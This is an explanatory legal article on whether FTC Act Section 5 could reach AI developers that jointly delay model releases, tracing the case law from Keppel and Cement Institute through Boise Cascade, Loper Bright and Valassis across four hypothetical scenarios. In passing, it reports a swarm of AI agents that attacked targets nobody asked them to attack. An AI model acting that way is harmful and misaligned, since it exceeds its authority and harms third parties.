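# FTC enforcement under Section 5 against joint delays of AI releases

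## Section 5 and the proposals to slow AI releases jointly

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a United States agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". This phrase covers everything prohibited by the older antitrust statutes and some conduct that they do not prohibit.

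That extra coverage matters to AI because in 2026 the heads of the largest American AI developers began to call publicly for slower development, and some of their proposals would require rivals to act together. Competition law normally treats an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a harm to customers. The developers answer that the products may be dangerous. The FTC has filed no known complaint against AI developers over a joint delay, so any analysis of how Section 5 would apply to one has to rely on cases from other industries.

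### What Section 5 bans, and how the Sherman Act differs

Section 5(a) prohibits "unfair methods of competition in or affecting commerce" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The first prohibition could apply to a joint delay. The second protects consumers, for instance from false advertising, and matters little here. Congress deliberately left "unfair methods of competition" undefined because legislators in 1914 expected businesses to invent new abuses faster than anyone could list them.

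The FTC usually enforces this ban in its own tribunal. The commissioners vote to issue a complaint, and an administrative judge hears the evidence. The commissioners then decide the case and can order the company to stop. A company that loses can ask a federal court of appeals to review the order. Customers and competitors cannot sue under Section 5.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the better-known law, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read it to forbid only unreasonable restraints. For a few kinds of agreement, most notably price fixing, judges presume harm and don't consider justifications. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its competitive benefits. In both cases the plaintiff must prove an agreement, meaning that two or more independent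 companies committed themselves to a common course. The commitment need not be written, and a jury can infer it from the companies' conduct, but similar behavior alone is not an agreement.

The Justice Department can enforce Section 1 through civil suits or criminal prosecution, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. State attorneys general can also sue, as can any person whose business or property the violation has injured. A private plaintiff who wins damages collects three times the loss.

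The FTC does not enforce the Sherman Act directly, but it can challenge the same conduct under Section 5 because the Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948) that conduct that violates the Sherman Act can also be an unfair method of competition. The FTC's power is more contested when the conduct violates neither the Sherman Act nor the Clayton Act, a 1914 statute that covers mergers and some exclusive contracts. Lawyers call a charge against such conduct a standalone claim. A typical standalone claim challenges a proposal to restrain competition that a rival turned down. Section 1 does not apply because no agreement exists, yet the FTC has obtained settlements over such proposals.

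A Section 1 claim against an AI developer is harder to prove than a standalone Section 5 claim, which requires no agreement, but it is far more expensive for the developer to lose. Only the FTC can bring a standalone claim, and a successful one leads first to an order about future conduct.

### Whom the FTC can reach

Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", with exceptions for banks, airlines and a few other businesses that Congress placed under separate regulators. AI developers are not among the exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Section 5 still covers them because they have shareholders and carry on business for profit.

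Nonprofit bodies are harder. The Act defines a corporation as one that operates for its own profit "or that of its members", and the Supreme Court applied those last words in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association was a nonprofit to which about three-quarters of California's dentists belonged. It lobbied and ran marketing campaigns for them, and its subsidiaries offered them insurance and financing on good terms. When the FTC challenged its limits on dentists' advertising, the association replied that the agency had no power over a nonprofit. The justices rejected that defense unanimously, because the association gave its profit-making members substantial economic benefits. (On the advertising rules themselves they divided, and sent the case back for a fuller analysis.)

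The FTC Act would probably cover an industry body for AI developers, as it covered the dentists' association. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety, is an obvious candidate, at least if its work saves its members money or helps them sell.

An independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests models for dangerous abilities, may well be outside the FTC's authority. In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a nonprofit blood bank accused of conspiring against commercial suppliers. The court held that the FTC Act did not cover the blood bank, which made no profit for itself or for any members. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether the FTC can reach a nonprofit that enriches no members but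 does substantial business or competes with ordinary companies. A charity that lives on donations and tests models for the public's benefit looks much like the blood bank, while an evaluator that developers fund and govern for their own convenience looks more like the dental association.

The doubt about whether Section 5 covers a nonprofit evaluator probably matters less than it seems to. The FTC could order the developers to stop taking part in the evaluator's scheme without acting against the evaluator itself. The Sherman Act has no comparable exception for nonprofits, so the Justice Department could also sue the evaluator if it joined an unlawful agreement.

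### The proposals of 2026

The legal problem was described in print before the main proposals appeared. Anthropic's in-house institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. On June 29, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

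Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the question practical on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
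2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination among developers were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In Amodei's view, the government would not have to take part in the developers' talks, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that the FTC's chairman was openly suspicious of this request.

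Other AI leaders replied quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

Altman, however, disagreed with Amodei about the waiver. He said OpenAI welcomed the idea of a federal framework for safety requirements but saw no need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. A day later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

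Altman and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Altman was talking about starting to build public confidence in AI safety, and much of that work, such as letting evaluators in and publishing test methods, involves no promise to a rival about timing. Amodei wanted legal protection for conversations about pace. The work Altman described could need no waiver even if those conversations do. Neither statement shows whether the contacts Lehane described ever covered when anyone would train or release a model.

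On September 18, four subscribers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' public replies were the acceptance. They seek triple damages and an injunction, though Huamani notes that they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

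By November, antitrust lawyers were discussing the question in general terms. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of experts whether the law should treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies.

Both companies returned to the subject on November 30, and their two texts differ in a way that matters legally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addressed lawmakers. The essay outlines legislation on five principles:

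- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

It then describes steps Anthropic had already taken, which Amodei calls "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

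OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is closer to an invitation to the industry. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, offer a starting point for shared safety standards and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI developers to agree on those limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In a separate policy post, OpenAI had called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". The November text also praises competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Antitrust enforcers would largely agree, but would ask how much competition would remain after developers agreed to limit capabilities.

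### One company's delay and a joint delay

As Amodei describes it, Anthropic's six-week postponement is one company's decision about its own product, and antitrust law rarely restricts such decisions. A company may hold a model back for safety, to save money or for no good reason, and Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement with another company. A monopolist that withholds a product to exclude rivals may face other claims, but these are rare. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that the law is stricter with joint action because the market loses independent decision-makers when competitors combine.

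If one developer holds back a model for three months, customers who want a better model can buy from a rival, and the developer loses sales. Its reputation may gain enough to make up for the lost revenue if it judged the danger correctly. If it exaggerated the danger, rivals will show this by releasing comparable models without harm. When all the leading developers hold back together, customers can't turn to a rival for a better model, and no comparable release tests whether the developers judged the danger correctly.

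Supporters of a joint delay rely on the same fact. A developer that slows down alone may lose the lead to someone less careful, and the signatories of the July statement described this pressure. Amodei argues in the September essay that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For a safety researcher, this is the main attraction of coordination, but an antitrust lawyer will read those words as describing the injury, since competition is supposed to impose a commercial cost on companies that fall behind. The dispute over joint delays is largely about which reading should prevail, and it does not arise when a company delays alone.

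From here on, "release restraint" means any coordination among rival developers that delays, limits or withholds the training or release of AI models. One company's own delay is not a release restraint, but it can become part of one if the company makes the delay conditional on what its rivals do, or postpones a model after a private conversation about rivals' models.

### Four test situations

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed design for a joint delay, in five steps. First, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Second, if a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Third, the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. Fourth, researchers analyze the capability and put precautions in place. Fifth, the developers resume only once they meet set safety thresholds.

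Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, with very different legal risks. In the first, pausing is entirely voluntary and public pressure is the only sanction. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all submit to a single auditor and agree to pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising, but single out antitrust law as an obstacle its designers would have to overcome.

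The four hypothetical situations below draw on that scheme and on the events of 2026. Each involves the same three for-profit American developers, which compete for the same customers and together sell most of the leading models.

In the *signed agreement*, the three developers promise each other to withhold any model above a capability threshold for 90 days. The threshold is a score on a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. During the 90 days, each company may keep training the model and using it internally, and all three can still sell their existing models at any price. This is close to Alaga and Schuett's version with a collective agreement, except that the pause ends on a fixed date rather than when the model is safe enough. That difference will matter when the companies try to justify the agreement.

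The *public invitation* is a hypothetical case with no agreement. The chief executive of one developer writes in a blog post that the company will delay its next model by 90 days if its two main rivals, named in the post, do the same. Neither rival answers, in public or in private, and a month later the company releases the model on its original schedule. The case involves only an offer, unlike the exchange of September 2026, in which Amodei's essay made one commitment without conditions and several rivals replied with approval.

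In a different hypothetical, the *parallel delay*, independent researchers publish evidence of a serious flaw common to all current models, and each of the three developers postpones its next release within five weeks. Each board acts on the advice of its own staff. No executive has discussed the matter with a counterpart at another company, and the developers that postpone later know of the earlier postponements only from the news. They may well have found it easier to wait once a rival was waiting too.

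The *shared testing scheme* keeps the common evaluator from Alaga and Schuett's single-auditor version but drops the promise to pause. Before each release, a developer runs an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities and sends the results to a nonprofit evaluator, which passes them to the other two developers. The reports contain no prices or release dates, and each company decides alone whether and when to release. A rival can still learn from a report that a new model is nearly ready and roughly how strong it is. A developer that learns a competitor failed a test can also guess that the competitor will be late and decide that it doesn't need to hurry its own release.

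## How far Section 5 reaches beyond the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies most easily to the signed agreement, because the document proves that the three developers committed to a common delay. In the other three test situations, nobody has promised a rival anything about a release date. Whether the FTC could act in those three depends on how far Section 5 reaches beyond the older statutes. The Supreme Court has described this extra reach as broad since 1934, but it has upheld very few orders that depended on it. In the early 1980s, appeals courts set aside the FTC's most ambitious attempts to use it, and since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

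### Routine charges and standalone claims

In most of its cases against agreements among competitors, the FTC charges an unfair method of competition but proves an agreement and an unreasonable restraint, as any plaintiff would have to under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Reviewing courts also apply the Sherman Act standard, as the Supreme Court did in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). In these cases, Section 5 lets the FTC use its own tribunal but does not reach conduct beyond the Sherman Act.

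A standalone claim leaves out at least one of those elements, so the FTC has to give some other reason for calling the conduct unfair. It is called standalone because it rests only on the words of Section 5, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), which argues for a narrower use of the power. The missing element may be the agreement, or proof of harm to the market, as when companies have signed contracts whose effects are still uncertain. The label describes the legal theory, not the conduct, so the FTC can plead both theories for the same conduct in one complaint.

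If the FTC had the signed agreement, it would have little reason to rely on a standalone claim. Under *Cement Institute*, it can charge the Sherman Act violation under Section 5, and it could win the same order on either theory. The parties would dispute whether a 90-day delay is unreasonable, a question on which there is more than a century of Sherman Act case law. The FTC could add a standalone claim as a fallback, but a court that had just found the delay reasonable would ask why it was still unfair, and the FTC would find few answers in the precedents.

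The FTC could challenge the public invitation or the parallel delay only through a standalone Section 5 claim, unless the invitation amounts to attempted monopolization, which is rare. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements to exchange information, such as the shared testing scheme, only if they harm competition. A standalone claim would let the FTC argue that the exchange is unfair before anyone has proved that harm.

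### The words of 1914 and the idea of incipiency

The argument for a broad reading of Section 5 has three premises:

1. Congress chose words wider than the law then in force and refused to define them.
2. Congress wanted the new agency to stop restraints early, before they grew into Sherman Act violations.
3. The Supreme Court accepted both points in a line of cases from 1934 to 1972 and has never overruled them.

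If all three hold, the FTC may forbid a method of competition that no antitrust statute forbids, and an AI developer cannot defend itself simply by showing that it made no agreement.

The evidence about Section 5's wording is good, and the Supreme Court collected much of it in *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). The Senate bill originally outlawed "unfair competition", which had a fairly narrow meaning in common law. After someone objected in debate that courts might confine the new agency to that meaning, a conference committee changed the phrase to "unfair methods of competition". The Senate committee took its argument against listing forbidden practices from a representative of Illinois manufacturers.

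The same record gives less support to reading Section 5 as having no limits. The Senate committee thought the agency and the courts could enforce its phrase as a legal standard, and that applying it would be no harder than deciding whether a rate was reasonable. Its examples were local price cutting, interlocking directorates and holding companies meant to restrain competition, all familiar ways of suppressing rivals. Senator Newlands, who introduced the bill, spoke more loosely of "a standard of morals in trade". A judge can find support in the record for two very different readings of Section 5, as an antitrust statute with imprecise boundaries or as a code of business ethics.

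Lawyers call the aim of early intervention "incipiency". In *Cement Institute*, the U.S. Supreme Court read the committee reports of 1914 as showing that Congress meant to reach practices that might lead to a restraint "if not stopped in its incipient stages". The FTC can call something the early stage of a violation only if it can describe the violation it would become. That is easy for the public invitation, since acceptance by the two rivals would have produced something close to the signed agreement. It is much harder for the parallel delay, because three boards that respond separately to the same published flaw are not obviously moving toward an agreement.

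### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court at first read Section 5 narrowly. In *FTC v. Gratz* (1920), it confined the agency to practices already regarded as immoral or as dangerous to competition.

*Keppel* abandoned that approach in a case about penny candy. Keppel and some forty other manufacturers sold assortments that worked as small lotteries. One box held 120 pieces at a cent each, four of which had a penny hidden in the wrapper. Shops near schools sold much of this candy to children, and the pieces were smaller or worse than those in ordinary boxes. Manufacturers who thought it wrong to encourage children to gamble either lost sales or reluctantly copied the scheme. Keppel argued that it deceived nobody, that the practice did not tend toward monopoly and that any competitor could do the same. The justices upheld the FTC's order anyway. To do so, they had to rule that Section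 5 extends past conduct likely to become a Sherman Act violation, so that ruling is a holding that binds lower courts.

How far it binds them is less clear. The Court relied on the exploitation of children and on a long-standing public policy against lotteries, and it said the FTC had no license for "censoring the morals of business men". In 1938 Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices, which would fit the candy boxes better today.

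*Keppel* also offers an analogy to AI that does not favor a case against a pause. The candy lottery penalized manufacturers with scruples, and developers who want to slow down describe their position similarly. On that analogy, the FTC's target would be the reckless developer. But *Keppel* upheld action by a public agency, and nothing in it allows the scrupulous companies to settle the matter by agreeing among themselves.

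*Cement Institute* involved a trade association and 74 manufacturers that quoted delivered prices under a common formula. Their prices matched to a fraction of a penny, even in sealed bids. When one producer undercut the rest, they drove the price at its plant from $1.45 a barrel to 75 cents, and it gave in within six weeks. The FTC had charged a combination, and the Court found enough evidence of one, so the outcome did not depend on what Section 5 covers without an agreement. But Justice Black wrote that conduct which "falls short of being a Sherman Act violation" may still be an unfair method of competition.

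The manufacturers had relied on a 1925 decision that allowed cement companies to share statistics through an association, as long as they did not act together on prices or production. Black answered that the FTC had now proved joint action of that kind, which was enough to reject the argument. He added that the FTC Act applied a different standard anyway. This implies that an exchange of information, such as one in a shared testing scheme, could survive a Sherman Act suit and still be unlawful under Section 5.

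The best-known sentence about incipiency comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Motion Picture Advertising Service Co., Inc.* (1953). The company distributed short advertising films and had exclusive contracts with almost 40% of the theaters in its area that showed them. It and three competitors together had exclusive contracts with about three-quarters of such theaters nationwide. The FTC limited the exclusive terms to one year. Upholding the order, Justice Douglas wrote that Congress meant the agency "to stop in their incipiency acts and practices which, when full blown, would violate" the Sherman and Clayton Acts. But he then concluded that these contracts already fell within the Sherman Act's prohibitions, so the statement about incipiency was unnecessary to the result.

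The majority also counted the contracts of all four companies together, although this complaint did not charge them with conspiring. That approach could help the FTC against parallel conduct. Justice Frankfurter, joined by Justice Burton, dissented. He wrote that the Court had never decided that the contracts of separate companies could be added up in this way to support a Sherman Act charge. He accepted that the FTC could "nip in the bud" practices that would later become violations. But he could not tell from its findings how these contracts would become violations, and he wanted the agency to work from "definable standards of illegality".

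*Federal Trade Commission v. Brown Shoe Co., Inc.* (1966) is the FTC's best authority for a standalone competition claim. Brown, the country's second-largest shoe manufacturer, gave some 650 shops benefits such as architectural plans and cheaper group insurance if they agreed not to stock conflicting lines. The Clayton Act would have required the FTC to prove that this arrangement might substantially lessen competition. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 5 required no such proof, and that the FTC could act whether the restraint was "completely full blown or not".

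Even so, the Court excused the FTC from proving something the agency believed it had already shown. The opinion under review, the Eighth Circuit's *Brown Shoe Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1964), quotes the FTC's conclusion that the program also met the Clayton Act's standards. Brown had also admitted having agreements with its shops. The case helps the FTC where developers have agreed to something and the harm is uncertain, as in the shared testing scheme, but it is weak support for a charge against companies that never agreed.

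The broadest language came in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). Shops gave out the company's trading stamps, which customers pasted into books and exchanged for gifts. When independent exchanges began to trade in the stamps, the company suppressed them, filing for 43 injunctions and sending threatening letters to 140 exchanges and 175 other businesses between 1957 and 1965. The FTC ordered it to stop. An appeals court set the order aside, ruling that the conduct violated neither the letter nor the spirit of the antitrust laws.

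The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that the FTC, in judging fairness, may act "like a court of equity" and consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws. But the Court refused to reinstate the FTC's order, because the agency had justified it on ordinary antitrust grounds that it no longer defended and had developed no standards for finding the conduct unfair on any other basis. The case went back to the FTC and ended in a consent order, so no court decided whether the company had competed unfairly.

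The Court's statement was more than a passing remark, since the justices had taken the case to decide how far Section 5 reaches. But they discussed competition and consumer protection together, and never showed how a wider idea of unfairness would apply to a dispute about competition alone. In 1994 Congress added a consumer-injury test to the statute for unfair acts or practices, but no comparable test for unfair methods of competition.

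Of these five decisions, only *Keppel* and *Brown Shoe* upheld an order that needed the wider reach of Section 5, and neither concerned rivals that had merely behaved alike. An appeals court upheld a charge based on parallel conduct alone in *Triangle Conduit v. FTC* (1948), where several manufacturers had each used the same pricing formula. The Supreme Court divided evenly, which left the ruling in place but set no national precedent. Congress and industry protested so strongly that most commissioners told a Senate subcommittee the decision applied only to conspiracies. The FTC did not base another ruling on parallel conduct alone for about thirty years.

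### The defeats of 1980

The FTC tried again with plywood. Mills in the American South quoted prices that included rail freight from the Pacific Northwest, although their plywood didn't come from there and most of it traveled by truck. The practice began when northwestern mills dominated the market and buyers wanted an easy way to compare prices. By the 1970s, the FTC thought that reason no longer justified it. The FTC charged five producers, which made more than half of the South's plywood sheathing. It found no open collusion among them, but reasoned that an artificial freight charge common to a whole industry must keep prices up, and left the producers to show otherwise.

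In *Boise Cascade Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce the order. Buyers had telephoned around for the best price and found real differences, and none testified against the practice. The producers' economist said that the form of the quotation did not affect the price, and the FTC called no expert. The judges thought the agency had offered "little more than a theory of the likely effect". They held that without evidence of an overt agreement to avoid price competition, the FTC must prove that a pricing system has actually fixed or stabilized prices. Condemning a widespread practice merely as an incipient threat, they said, would "blur the distinction between guilty and innocent commercial behavior".

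By analogy, the FTC would have to prove that the three parallel postponements weakened competition. It might try to show that customers paid more, or waited longer, than they would have if each developer had ignored the others. The published flaw makes that comparison difficult, because it gave every developer its own reason to wait.

The analogy is loose, though. The Ninth Circuit relied on decades of law about delivered pricing, and no such body of law exists for product releases. It also declined to decide whether conscious parallelism, in which companies knowingly follow one another without agreeing to, can ever violate Section 5. Still, a company may seek review of an FTC order in any circuit where it resides or does business. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so they could choose the Ninth Circuit, where *Boise Cascade* is precedent.

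In *Official Airline Guides, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order on legal grounds that better evidence would not have overcome. The publisher of the standard guide to flight schedules listed connecting flights on the large certificated airlines but not on small commuter airlines. A traveler from Los Angeles to Rutland, Vermont, might learn of a connection through Boston and miss a more convenient one through New York. The FTC found that this put commuter airlines at a disadvantage on routes they shared with larger ones, and that the publisher had no good reason for it. Adding the flights eventually cost the publisher $6,000.

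The judges accepted all of this and still ruled for the publisher, which did not compete with any airline and had nothing to gain from hurting one. They wrote that if Section 5 required the publisher to treat airlines evenly, the FTC would have "too much power to substitute its own business judgment" for that of a monopolist. They gave the example of a town's only supermarket having to stock a second brand of frozen vegetables because the FTC thought the brand needed the sales.

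This decision offers much more reassurance to a developer that delays a model entirely on its own than to one that coordinates with rivals. The Second Circuit said older cases about joint refusals to deal raised a different problem. It protected a monopolist's choice only if the company did not act coercively and had no purpose to restrain competition or expand its monopoly.

The Second Circuit set aside a third order in 1984, in *Ethyl*, a case about gasoline additives. The Chamber of Commerce gives the same explanation for all three defeats: the FTC had no clear criteria, businesses could not tell how to comply, and nothing limited the agency's discretion. But the orders failed for rather different reasons. The plywood order failed mainly for lack of evidence, and the FTC might have won with better price data. The airline order failed because the judges saw no clear limit to the FTC's theory.

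To avoid both failures and win a standalone case over a release restraint, the FTC would need evidence of harm and a rule that developers could follow in advance. A developer could follow a rule against offering to delay on condition that its rivals delay, but not a rule against delaying while its rivals are delaying, because that could push it to release a model it believes is dangerous.

*James Cooper on the Limits of Section 5's Scope*, a post on the competition law blog Truth on the Market, says the early Supreme Court cases appeared to grant the FTC wide power, which later setbacks scaled back. That is a roughly accurate account of what the FTC can expect in an appeals court, but appeals courts cannot overrule the Supreme Court, which has not reviewed a standalone competition order since 1972. A company that relied on the 1980 appeals court decisions would need today's justices to agree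 with them more than with *Sperry & Hutchinson*. That seems fairly likely, given the Court's recent suspicion of agency power.

### Loper Bright and the intelligible principle

*Keppel* and *Cement Institute* also helped the FTC because the justices gave weight to the agency's opinion of what was unfair, on the grounds that Congress had created an expert body to form one. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) later established a general rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to it simply because the statute is ambiguous.

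"Unfair methods of competition" is among the most open-ended phrases in federal law, so the FTC stands to lose a good deal of power to interpret it. The Chamber of Commerce concludes that enforcement will now depend on the courts' interpretations, not the FTC's. That seems correct for the outer boundary of Section 5. If the FTC announced that companies can violate Section 5 by delaying releases in parallel, a court would not have to defer to that reading, though it could still find the agency's reasons persuasive.

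*Loper Bright* left the Supreme Court's own interpretations in place, however, and the cases from *Keppel* to *Sperry & Hutchinson* all predate *Chevron*. It also lets Congress leave choices to an agency. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) quotes the justices' statement that courts "must respect the delegation" when a statute validly grants authority. The 1914 Senate report, which proposed to "leave it to the commission to determine what practices were unfair", reads very much like a delegation. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) points out that courts still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices. Courts would therefore still give weight to a well-supported finding that a delay had harmed customers.

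Relying on delegation invites a constitutional objection. Congress may not hand over its power to legislate, and when it leaves decisions to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them. If Section 5 allows the FTC to forbid whatever it considers unfair, a developer's lawyers will ask what the principle is. They will quote *Sperry & Hutchinson* against the agency, since "public values" outside the antitrust laws have no obvious boundary.

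This objection is unlikely to bring down the statute. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). The decision it discusses, from June 2025, rejected a challenge to the way the government funds telephone and internet subsidies. One of the 1935 cases supports the FTC. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* the justices struck down a law that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. They contrasted it with the FTC Act, under which an agency judges particular conduct after a complaint, a hearing and findings that a court can review.

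The objection could still persuade judges to read Section 5 narrowly. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes two relevant ideas in the 2025 opinions. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the acceptable degree of discretion depends on the scope of the power, and Section 5 covers most of the economy. The Court also looks to the wider statutory context for a principle missing from the provision itself. For Section 5, the nearest context is the Sherman and Clayton Acts, which Congress wanted the FTC to reinforce. A judge who reasoned this way would probably still let the FTC stop incipient antitrust violations, but not conduct that is unfair only for reasons outside antitrust policy. The FTC could then still challenge the public invitation, because accepting it would have created an agreement covered by Section 1. It would have a much weaker case against the parallel delay.

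### The non-compete rule

The orders described so far concerned particular companies. In January 2023 the FTC tried to use its competition power on the whole economy by proposing a rule that would make it an unfair method of competition for employers to use non-compete clauses. These clauses bar workers from joining or starting a rival business after they leave. The final rule, adopted in April 2024, would have banned almost all new clauses and canceled most existing ones.

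In August 2024, before the rule took effect, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide in *Ryan v. FTC*. The FTC had relied on Section 6(g) of the FTC Act, which mentions rules "for the purpose of carrying out" the Act. The judge held that this provision lets the FTC make rules about its own procedures, but not create new legal duties about unfair methods of competition. She also found that the agency had not justified such a broad ban.

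A judge in Pennsylvania had concluded a month earlier that the FTC probably did have the power. An appeals court had also upheld an FTC rule on gasoline octane ratings in *National Petroleum Refiners v. FTC* (1973), a decision that the Chamber of Commerce, which joined the Texas suit against the rule, calls questionable. No appeals court resolved the conflict, because the FTC's new leadership withdrew the agency's appeals in 2025 and accepted the loss.

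The Texas ruling did not establish that non-compete clauses are fair, and the FTC still challenges them through individual cases and warning letters. It would probably have to treat release restraints the same way. A general rule against them would rely on a rulemaking power that the agency stopped defending in 2025, and opponents could sue in Texas again. A rule declaring certain safety pauses fair would meet the same obstacle, because it too would be a binding rule on unfair methods of competition. The FTC can publish guidance about its intentions, but to forbid a release restraint it would have to charge particular developers and prove what they did.

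## Invitations and parallel delays without an agreement

Without a general rule, the FTC would have to base a case against a public invitation or a parallel delay on what particular executives said and did. Since 1992 it has settled at least a dozen invitation cases, in which a company proposed a restraint to a rival and nobody could prove that the rival accepted. The main precedent on companies that behave alike without an agreement is *Ethyl*, which the FTC lost.

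### Why an unaccepted offer escapes Section 1

An invitation to collude is an unaccepted proposal to a rival to restrain competition, so it lacks the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. Unlike many criminal laws, Section 1 does not punish attempts.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids attempts to monopolize, and the Justice Department has sometimes used it against invitations to collude. In *United States v. American Airlines* (1984), American's president told the head of Braniff, who was recording the call, to raise fares by 20% and promised to do the same the next morning. A federal appeals court let the government's suit proceed because the two airlines together carried about three-quarters of the passengers at Dallas–Fort Worth and would have jointly controlled that market if Braniff had accepted. The Chamber of Commerce notes that the theory works only where acceptance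 would bring the companies close to monopoly power. It adds that the Justice Department obtained a guilty plea in a criminal Section 2 case during the Biden administration.

Section 5 is the government's best option against the public invitation, because a Section 2 case or a fraud charge would be hard to prove. The three developers sell most of the leading models, but under Section 2 the government would have to show that those models form a separate market. It would also have to show that delaying the next generation for 90 days, while the present one stayed on sale at competing prices, would give the companies monopoly power. That is much harder to argue than it is for a 20% fare increase. Prosecutors have also charged rejected price-fixing offers as mail or wire fraud, but a sincere, signed blog post would give them little evidence of deception.

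### Valassis

Valassis Communications and its only competitor, News America Marketing, printed the coupon booklets that come with American Sunday newspapers. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc.* (2006), alleges that Valassis raised its minimum price in June 2001 from $6.00 to $6.30 per page per thousand booklets and expected News America to follow. News America took its customers instead. Valassis abandoned the increase after eight months, and by 2004 prices had fallen below $5.

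On July 22, 2004, Valassis held its quarterly conference call with stock analysts, which anyone could hear over the internet. Its executives knew that News America would be listening. Alan Schultz, the chief executive, opened the call by announcing a new strategy. Valassis would give up its goal of winning back half the market and would defend its existing customers at whatever price that took. But it would quote News America's customers no less than the old price of $6.00, which was well above the going rate. Schultz also explained how Valassis would price its share of the business from customers that used both companies, and gave the date on which four low bids to News America's customers would expire.

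He then said that Valassis would look for concrete evidence of News America's intentions and did not expect "to read the tea leaves". If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, he said, "then we will go back to our previous strategy".

The FTC found no adequate evidence that News America had accepted. It charged Valassis anyway, alleging that the company meant to facilitate collusion and had no legitimate business purpose for what it said. The agency defended this approach in the FTC's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006), which gives three reasons for punishing an offer that nobody demonstrably took up:

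- It can be hard to tell whether a rival has accepted.
- Even a rejected offer tells the rival what the other company wants, which makes later coordination easier.
- Such offers are potentially harmful and do no legitimate good, so deterring them costs little.

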